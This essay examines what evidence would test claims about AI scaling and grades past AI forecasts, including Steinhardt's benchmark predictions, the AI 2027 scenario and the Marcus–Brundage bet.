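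Gains from longer thinking can also be mistaken for gains from training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. He concludes that such increases in reinforcement learning compute were possible only because developers started from a very low base, and that most further gains from reasoning models will require much longer thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Both points seem fair. Ord's ratio is too uncertain to use in a forecast, but a test of training compute should still give every model the same thinking budget.

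### The comparison that would isolate compute

The cleanest test would train several models with different amounts of pre-training compute but the same text mixture, reinforcement-learning tasks, harness and thinking budget. Any consistent difference in their scores would then come from the difference in compute.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, using eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024. The models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the post assumes that their methods hardly differed because they came out so close together. GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, did as well as this trend predicted or slightly better.

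That is decent evidence that larger pre-training runs still helped. But GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, so OpenAI presumably had better methods by then. If compute explains all of the improvement, those methods added almost nothing, which is hard to believe. So the trend from the Llama models may be too steep, or noise in a few benchmarks may have hidden too flat a trend for compute, and we can't tell which from a single pair of models.

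Comparing GPT-4.5 with a small recent model has the opposite problem. According to a comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, Kimi K2, an open model that also lacks reasoning training, used 100 to 200 times less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. That gap is large enough to produce a clear effect, but the two companies used different methods and data.

A developer could measure compute and methods together by training four models. The scores here are made up.

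| | Old compute | Ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40% | 45% |
| New method | 50% | 70% |

The score rises by 30 points in total. Extra compute adds 5 points with the old method and 20 with the new one, so a supporter and a sceptic could both cite correct figures that differ by a factor of four. They should agree beforehand which row to use. The row with the new method is the sensible choice for a forecast about future assistants, because developers won't go back to the old one.

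### What each side would count as evidence

At the start of 2025, Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described a slow and a fast path to AGI, which he defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, larger models bring only modest gains, and reasoning models improve mainly on problems with clear right answers. Agents lose track of their plans and fall for scams. By 2035, AI has changed everyday life about as much as the smartphone did.

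On Newman's fast path, reasoning methods spread to tasks without clear answers, people use agents for longer and longer jobs, and a larger model brings a broad advance like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically. If this path was right, Newman expected major progress on many of these indicators in 2025 and on nearly all in 2026. Even on this path, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028.

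Most of his indicators lack thresholds, so two people could disagree about whether an advance was broad or whether agents were in widespread use. A reader of his draft also asked how anyone could know that reasoning models weren't improving on tasks without clear answers, since performance on such tasks is hard to measure. Blind comparisons by experts, as in GDPval, partly address this problem.

The indicators also measure the speed of progress better than they measure scaling. Newman's fast path needs about one unexpected breakthrough a year, each at least as important as reasoning models, and he suspects that one of them must let AI learn continuously. If AGI arrived that way, it would support the claim about the date but refute the claim that scaling is sufficient.

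Continuous learning would make a good test of the sufficiency claim. In one of Newman's examples, an AI gets better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches. An examiner could compare its success rate in the first 100 pitches and the last 100, using similar customers and allowing only methods from a list fixed in advance. People still dispute whether present methods could do this. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that language models need a new architecture, because neither reinforcement learning nor keeping notes in the context window can really replace continual learning. If an assistant that relied only on such notes improved as fast as a human salesperson, that would be strong evidence against this view.

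Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) is more pessimistic about present methods. Ruthenis accepts the scaling laws but points out that they measure how well models predict, not how useful they are. He expected each new GPT model to improve less than the last, and reinforcement learning to make models reliable only in fixed kinds of task. He thought language models would become useful tools, but that AGI would need a different approach, which would probably come in the 2030s.

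He named one outcome that might overturn all this, AI solving mathematics, but didn't define it. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, so a high score on that benchmark wouldn't count against him. Readers asked what would change his mind, and one complained that his answers amounted to waiting until language models were already AGI. Another defended him, saying people have often mistaken success at a narrow task for a sign of general intelligence, so only tests close to AGI are left.

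The defence has some force, but it doesn't cover his prediction that future models would make "meaningless benchmark jumps". That prediction has the same fault that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find in the strong scaling hypothesis. We can't test a supporter's claim that unspecified abilities will appear, or a sceptic's dismissal of benchmark gains if the sceptic doesn't say which ones would matter.

Ruthenis's prediction about GPT-5 shows why the wording matters. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 slightly more than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, which seems to refute him. But he also expected OpenAI to use the name GPT-5 for a combination of its existing products instead of a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute, so he could fairly reply that nobody had tested his view of scaling. A prediction about "a model with 100 times GPT-4's training compute" would have avoided the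 problem.

*AI in 2025* (2025) reaches a milder version of his conclusion. It says AI is much more impressive than a year earlier but not proportionally more useful, and that the gains are consistent with developers training models on more kinds of task. This suggests a test that would be fair to both sides: a judge invents a new kind of office task after the developers have finished training. If larger models do better on it by the predicted amount, they have gained something beyond practice on the kinds of task they were trained on.

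The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, located the disagreement more precisely. He set out the argument for scaling in four steps:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. Loss might fall all the way to the limit set by the randomness of text.
3. A model that understood every pattern in its text would have a large share of all human abilities.
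4. Loss falls fast enough to make models noticeably smarter at a scale that people can afford.

He accepted the first three and doubted the last. Models might need ten times more compute to become noticeably smarter, or they might need 10^100 times more. The abilities people want may depend on the last tiny fraction of loss, which no affordable model would remove.

nostalgebraist argued that when a larger model answers a question better, it may have become better at the task or better at guessing what the questioner wants. He therefore wanted tests that give a model a direct incentive to use what it has learned, as food at the end of a maze does for a mouse. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained separately on each task. It would count against his argument if large models did much better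 than small ones after both had the same extra training on a task.

The best reply is that he had too little evidence on large models. He partly conceded this in notes added in November 2021, saying he no longer fully endorsed everything in the post and mentioning early BIG-Bench results in which two of four example tasks improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. Later models have done things GPT-3 couldn't, but many had extensive reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show what lower loss achieved. Giving the same reinforcement learning to a small and a large pre-trained model would be close to the test he asked for.

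The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their 2024 essay "AI scaling myths", on the site AI Snake Oil, that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They argued that scaling laws predict only how well a model guesses the next word, and that no comparable law predicts which abilities will appear. High-quality text was also becoming scarce. They estimated that transcribing all of YouTube would yield far less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had already used for Llama 3.

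They also warned that a trend can stop without notice. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s mainly because airlines preferred to save fuel, and chip makers stopped raising clock speeds when doing so became too costly and brought little benefit. Developers might stop building larger models because customers want cheaper ones. That would end the trend, but it would neither confirm nor disconfirm the claim about ability, since nobody would have found out what a larger model could do.

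Similarly, by December 2024 many people already thought scaling had stopped working because no lab had produced a convincing leap since GPT-4 (Willison 2024, discussing a later essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl). But Epoch AI calculates that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The lack of a leap was weak evidence about scaling because few labs had trained models with much more compute.

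Narayanan and Kapoor leaned towards the view that language models learn only tasks represented in their training data, partly because the models did badly on tests of new skills. The strongest objection to their essay is that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, in the same harness as every other company's models. This is strong evidence that language models can learn new tasks. It doesn't refute the essay's claim about "scaling alone", because developers had added reasoning methods in the meantime, but that claim is so narrow that few developers would dispute it.

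People who say that scaling has failed can be as vague as those who say it works. Participants in one forum discussion distinguished six meanings of "scaling breaks down". One participant argued that both sides should be equally precise, and ranked the six meanings by how strongly each would count as evidence against scaling. He took scaling to be the claim that more compute and data reliably make AI better at economically important jobs.

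| What "scaling breaks down" could mean | His ranking |
|---|---|
| Loss no longer follows a straight line on a logarithmic plot, after subtracting the unavoidable part | Weakest evidence |
| Loss does follow the line, but performance on tasks doesn't improve | Somewhat stronger |
| Performance improves, but too slowly to be worth the money | Strongest evidence short of refutation |
| One of these problems persists even with better or synthetic data | Refutes scaling |
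| Pre-trained models, reasoning models and agents all fail to benefit | Refutes scaling |
| Nothing that developers can scale within two or three years succeeds enough to justify clusters costing about $100 billion | Refutes scaling |

The ranking suits someone who cares about economic results, but not someone testing the loss claim, because only the first outcome could refute that claim. The last outcome is also less conclusive than he suggests, because investors might refuse to pay for a $100 billion cluster after interest rates rose, even if a larger model would have been much better.

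### A model pre-registration

Both sides can agree on a test and still argue about its wording. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, which its author first judged to have failed and then found more ambiguous than she had assumed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) states what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts, which is good practice.

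To test the ability claim, suppose a developer has trained three models by the same method, with 1, 3 and 10 units of compute, which complete 20%, 26% and 33% of a set of office tasks. The odds of success double with each tenfold increase in compute, so a supporter of scaling predicts 50% for a model with 100 units. A sceptic thinks the gains are about to level off and predicts 36%.

| Part | Agreed wording |
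|---|---|
| Claim | Ten times more pre-training compute raises success on office tasks by about as much as the smaller models suggest |
| Rival claim | The gains level off, and the larger model does only slightly better |
| Test | The model with 100 units attempts 600 new office tasks from the same population, which an independent university has kept sealed |
| Held fixed | Training method, mixture of text, reinforcement-learning tasks, harness, thinking budget, and one attempt per task |
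| Judge | Experts who don't know which model did the work; each result passes or fails as a whole, and the university also publishes partial credit |
| Date | Both sides register their forecasts before training starts; the university publishes the result by 31 December 2027 |
| Counts for scaling | 47% or more |
| Counts against scaling | 39% or less |
| Changes nothing | Anything in between |
| Void | The developer cancels the run or changes the method, or the tasks leak |
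| If the score is 47% or more | The sceptic concedes that compute alone still improves office work at this scale, and can't credit the gain to the harness or call the tasks meaningless. The sceptic may still say that the gain isn't worth its cost or that AGI needs new ideas. |
| If the score is 39% or less | The supporter concedes that the predicted gain did not arrive, and can't point to some other ability that improved. The supporter may still say that loss keeps falling or that reinforcement learning will help. |

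The gap between the thresholds allows for errors in the forecasts. In Epoch AI's back-tests of average benchmark scores, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute missed by 6 points on average. If both forecasts here are equally uncertain and their errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a score of 47% or more is about 66% if the supporter is right and 7% if the sceptic is. A judge who started with even odds would be about 90% confident in the supporter's view after such a score, and about 10% confident after a score of 39% or less. These shifts are much larger than those in the earlier example, to 57% and 33%, because the two sides made clearly different predictions.

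The developer should also publish the loss of all four models. If the loss falls as predicted but the score is only 36%, the result is consistent with the loss claim but contradicts the ability claim, as we would expect from nostalgebraist's argument. If the loss is also higher than predicted, the larger model may have scored badly because scaling failed at the earlier step, from compute to loss.

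## How earlier forecasts came out

Most people who forecast AI progress have named a score and a date without first agreeing with a rival on what the result would show. Grading their forecasts still gives some idea of how far to trust the next one. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a useful record in 2021 by commissioning forecasts of benchmark scores for each June from 2022 to 2025.

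### Grading a dated forecast

The grader should start with the exact wording of the forecasting question. One of Steinhardt's benchmarks was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. After GPT-4 scored 84.3% on it with the help of code, readers of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) disagreed about whether the score counted. One reader, who had helped collect the human results, said a 2022 comment on Metaculus had ruled out calculators. Another found no such rule in the question's text.

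A forecast's deadline can affect its grade as much as its wording does. For the first deadline, 30 June 2022, forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH. The best score was about 7% until that day, when a model called Minerva scored 50.3%. The prediction was therefore far too low, but it would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. The grader should use the result that stood at the deadline, but also report the scores just before and after it.

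Late corrections can also change how accurate a forecast looks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* first gave the best 2025 score on OSWorld as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the 60% forecast.

The scoring rule depends on the type of forecast. If the forecaster gave a range of scores with probabilities, the grader checks where the result fell in that range. About one result in ten should fall outside a good forecaster's 90% interval. For a yes-or-no question, a common choice is the Brier score:

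(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity in 2025, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would get. A fourth question, on persuasion, was void because OpenAI dropped that category.

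Those three questions all depend on how one company judges its own models, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated questions would. Metaculus suggests giving each question in a group of N logically related ones a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three related questions get a weight of 0.5 each, so together they count as 1.5 questions. A group of 64 counts as about six. Deciding which questions are related takes judgement, so the grader should set the weights before the results are known.

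A short record is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, even when the questions are weighted sensibly. Metaculus compared AI forecasting bots with professional forecasters and couldn't show that any bot was better, although some had answered questions with a total weight of 47. Most records of AI forecasts are much shorter.

Who grades the forecasts also matters. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its ten forecasts from 2025. Its success rate is 20% or 70%, depending on whether partial hits count. The report gives a reason for each verdict, so readers can regrade the forecasts themselves.

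### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

The 2021 forecasts came from Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Besides MATH, they covered MMLU (multiple-choice exams from school to professional level), a test of recognising actions in videos, and a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

| Benchmark | Due | Forecast made in August 2021 | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
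| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too low; outside the 90% interval |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low; outside the 90% interval |
| Video recognition | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly too low |
| Altered images | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Slightly too high |
| MATH | June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | Far too low |

Better-paid forecasters were also too cautious. Steinhardt paid a respected group about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, which was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

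The next year's forecasts were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus did slightly better than he did, but Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU. Forecasters may have learned from Minerva, but two results are too few to be sure.

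Steinhardt had also written down where he expected the gains to come from, so he could check his reasons. He guessed that a larger model, more training text and a better balance between the two added about 11 points on MATH, training on worked solutions that had reached the right answer added 8, and having less mathematical training data took away 1, for a total rise of 18 points. He had foreseen most of these causes but forgotten that the next model would train on more text. On MMLU, he correctly expected general scaling to be the main cause. These are rough estimates, because OpenAI hadn't published the details of GPT-4's training.

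His 2023 forecast for "GPT2030", a typical large model in 2030, isn't due yet. He expected it to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems, and guessed very roughly that it could work for several human days before needing a reset or feedback. GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath and on METR's week-long tasks suggest both predictions may come true early. However, FrontierMath mostly checks answers rather than proofs, and a 50% success rate on week-long tasks doesn't mean a model can work unattended for a week.

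Another of his predictions was too broad to be a good test. He expected GPT2030 to produce words at five times the speed of human thought, with a range from 0.5 to 20 times. GPT-4 was already within that range when he made the prediction.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast long-term risks and related shorter-term events. Some were experts in those subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had an answer, and the two groups had done about equally well overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

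Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test. The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, but the best score was already 69.6% by 30 June 2023. They had raised their forecast by then, after hearing about Minerva.

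The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. Its survey in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covered AI's effect on AI research, and technology companies' valuations and hiring. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also from the Institute, reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, panelists came to expect AI to have a greater impact. This change in expectations doesn't show that the earlier forecasts were wrong, because it isn't an outcome. Expectations like these can't be judged yet, since one question covers AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years.

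Another of the panel's questions will be hard to grade even in December 2030, when it falls due. It asks what percentage of panelists will choose each of several descriptions of AI progress at that time. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of them will choose the slow description gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure, so an answer of 30% can't be read as a 30% probability of slow progress.

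### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's article analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected AI to advance quickly. They made their forecasts around the end of 2024.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
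| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Somewhat too high |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% | Much too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Much too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% | Much too high |

The SWE-bench forecast was perhaps better than it looks, since OpenAI's later audit implies that the highest score a model could legitimately reach is about 84%. Epoch AI thought flawed tasks were too rare to explain the shortfall, but it wrote that before the audit.

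*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose especially slowly. The scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

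The grade for coding time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published line, since readers had no other prediction to rely on. The 1.04 figure is still useful for judging the model.

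The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category is reasonable because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and, by Metaculus's formula, would count as about 2.6 independent predictions.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put progress by the summer of 2026 at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, or "about 75%", up from the earlier estimate. The increase is weak evidence that progress sped up, because the authors had removed the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one that missed on SWE-bench, and about late-2025 computing power. They also acknowledged errors about the wider world, since public concern about AI hadn't risen as they expected and China didn't seem to have merged its AI projects into one.

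Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, had a median date of 2030 for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers, about three years later than in the scenario. The scenario's 65% grade therefore doesn't show that his own forecast was too early.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets the stakes at 10 to 1. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

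At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, he would need roughly an 89% chance of success on each, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides only who chooses the charities. The odds are therefore only a rough guide to what Brundage believes. The 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

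The judges haven't ruled yet, so the middle column below is a provisional assessment.

| Task | Position in late 2026 | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the twists, "know when to laugh", summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters | Uncertain. Systems that watch video still find it hard to speak up at the right moment. | How a judge can tell that an AI knows when to laugh |
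| 2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably close | How many errors "reliably" allows |
| 3. Write engaging biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* length and quality, without obvious hallucinations | Possible with good sources, but models still tend to guess when they don't know | Whether an error counts as obvious if only a relative of the dead person would notice it |
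| 4. Learn the basics of "almost any" new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Partly met. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. | Whether small puzzle games are enough, and which harness counts |
| 5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Possible if software checks every citation | How many briefs the AI must write without a mistake |
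| 6. Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from an ordinary-language description or a non-expert's requests | Probably not met. METR's week-long horizon is for 50% success. | Whether anyone can show that a program has no bugs, and how much existing code it may use |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Probably not met | Who decides what is Pulitzer-calibre |
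| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement | Probably not met | Whether a script can qualify before anyone films it |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | Probably not met | Whether judges can recognise such a discovery within months |
| 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | Uncertain, but probably the closest of the last four | How much background material the AI may have to formalise as well |

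Tasks 7 to 9 will probably decide the bet. Marcus wins if AI fails all three, even if it does everything else perfectly. One reader objected that these tasks go beyond what AGI requires, and another thought the books and screenplays might be feasible. The objection seems right for the usual sense of AGI, since few people could do even one of the three. Marcus could therefore win even if most people would call the AI generally intelligent.

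The amendment to the mathematics task set a clear pass mark but left open how much extra material the AI may have to work through. After a mathematician raised concerns, the test became 20 papers from different fields, and the AI must convert all 20 proofs. This is hard, because a system that succeeds on 95% of such papers has only a 36% chance of converting all 20. Some proofs also rely on results that nobody has formalised. The AI may have to work through up to N more pages for these, and the terms give N as "TBA".

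The judges also have to decide whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so they could accept a task that nobody has tried. This avoids penalising AI for tasks with no commercial value, but it could lead to arguments about what a system would have done. It would be better to fund an attempt at any task on which the judges disagree.

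The terms could also cause a dispute over the number of systems. They rule out "10 completely separate systems" and allow some tailoring, but don't say how much. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a stricter forecast from Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Marcus could be right about that and still lose the bet, because the bet allows more than one system.

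### Artificial tasks and real ones

Newman observed in 2023 that forecasters had been too cautious about artificial tasks and too hopeful about self-driving cars. The 2021 and 2022 forecasts mostly support him on artificial tasks, though the one for altered images was too high.

In 2025, results beat the median forecast on four of the survey's five benchmarks, but only barely on two of them. The SWE-bench forecasts in both the survey and *AI 2027* were too high. Planned Obsolescence reports that a January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of that year already looked too low by early March. Forecasters therefore still seem to underestimate benchmark progress, but less than they did in 2021.

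The real-world results were mixed. Forecasters expected too much public concern, and *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI would speed up research. One of the scenario's authors commented on Second Thoughts that the poor grade for the research speedup mostly reflects a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start. Revenue doesn't fit Newman's pattern. Even if the survey had given the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion and forecasters had assumed it would triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

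However, revenue depends on how many people pay for AI rather than on whether it can do a particular task, and many will pay for an assistant whose work they have to check. A self-driving car has to work without a person checking it. Newman's observation may hold for tasks that AI must do alone in the real world, but these forecasts include too few of those to tell.

An older bet comes closer to a fair test. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* lists both artificial and physical conditions, including a score above 80% on all MMLU tasks and a robot that can wash dishes and put them away without breaking any. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* also lists Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, although a strict judge might require more than 80% in every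 subject. Robots still struggle with household tasks they haven't practised. These results fit Newman's pattern, but the bettors didn't say when they expected each condition to be met, so the results don't show that anyone was too hopeful about the robot.

### What the record says about scaling

The results of earlier forecasts are evidence against the expectation that progress on benchmarks would stall soon after 2021. We can learn much less from them about whether scaling caused the progress, because most of the forecasts would have come out the same whatever the cause.

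The 2025 results are the clearest example of evidence that fits different views of scaling. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimates, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which came out that February. If this is right, FrontierMath and RE-Bench scores rose about as much as forecasters expected while the largest training runs hardly grew. Someone who thinks pre-training has run its course could cite this as evidence, and so could someone who thinks scaling now happens mainly through reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

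Sceptics of scaling don't always make lower forecasts. Ruthenis, for example, was too hopeful about FrontierMath, on which the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. If Brundage wins his bet with Marcus, AI will have become much more capable, but, as with the survey, the result won't show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

Two forecasters connected scores to causes. Finnveden estimated how much more compute GPT-3's successors would need, and Steinhardt listed the sources of improvement he expected on MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt's results are modest evidence that scaling mattered between 2022 and 2023, but he had to guess how much each source contributed.

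Forecasters could make their predictions more informative by giving separate numbers for different amounts of training compute. For example, someone might have predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025 if the largest training run grew tenfold, and 25% if it didn't grow. The actual score of 40.7% would then have been evidence that something other than larger training runs was driving progress, if companies had disclosed how much compute they used.
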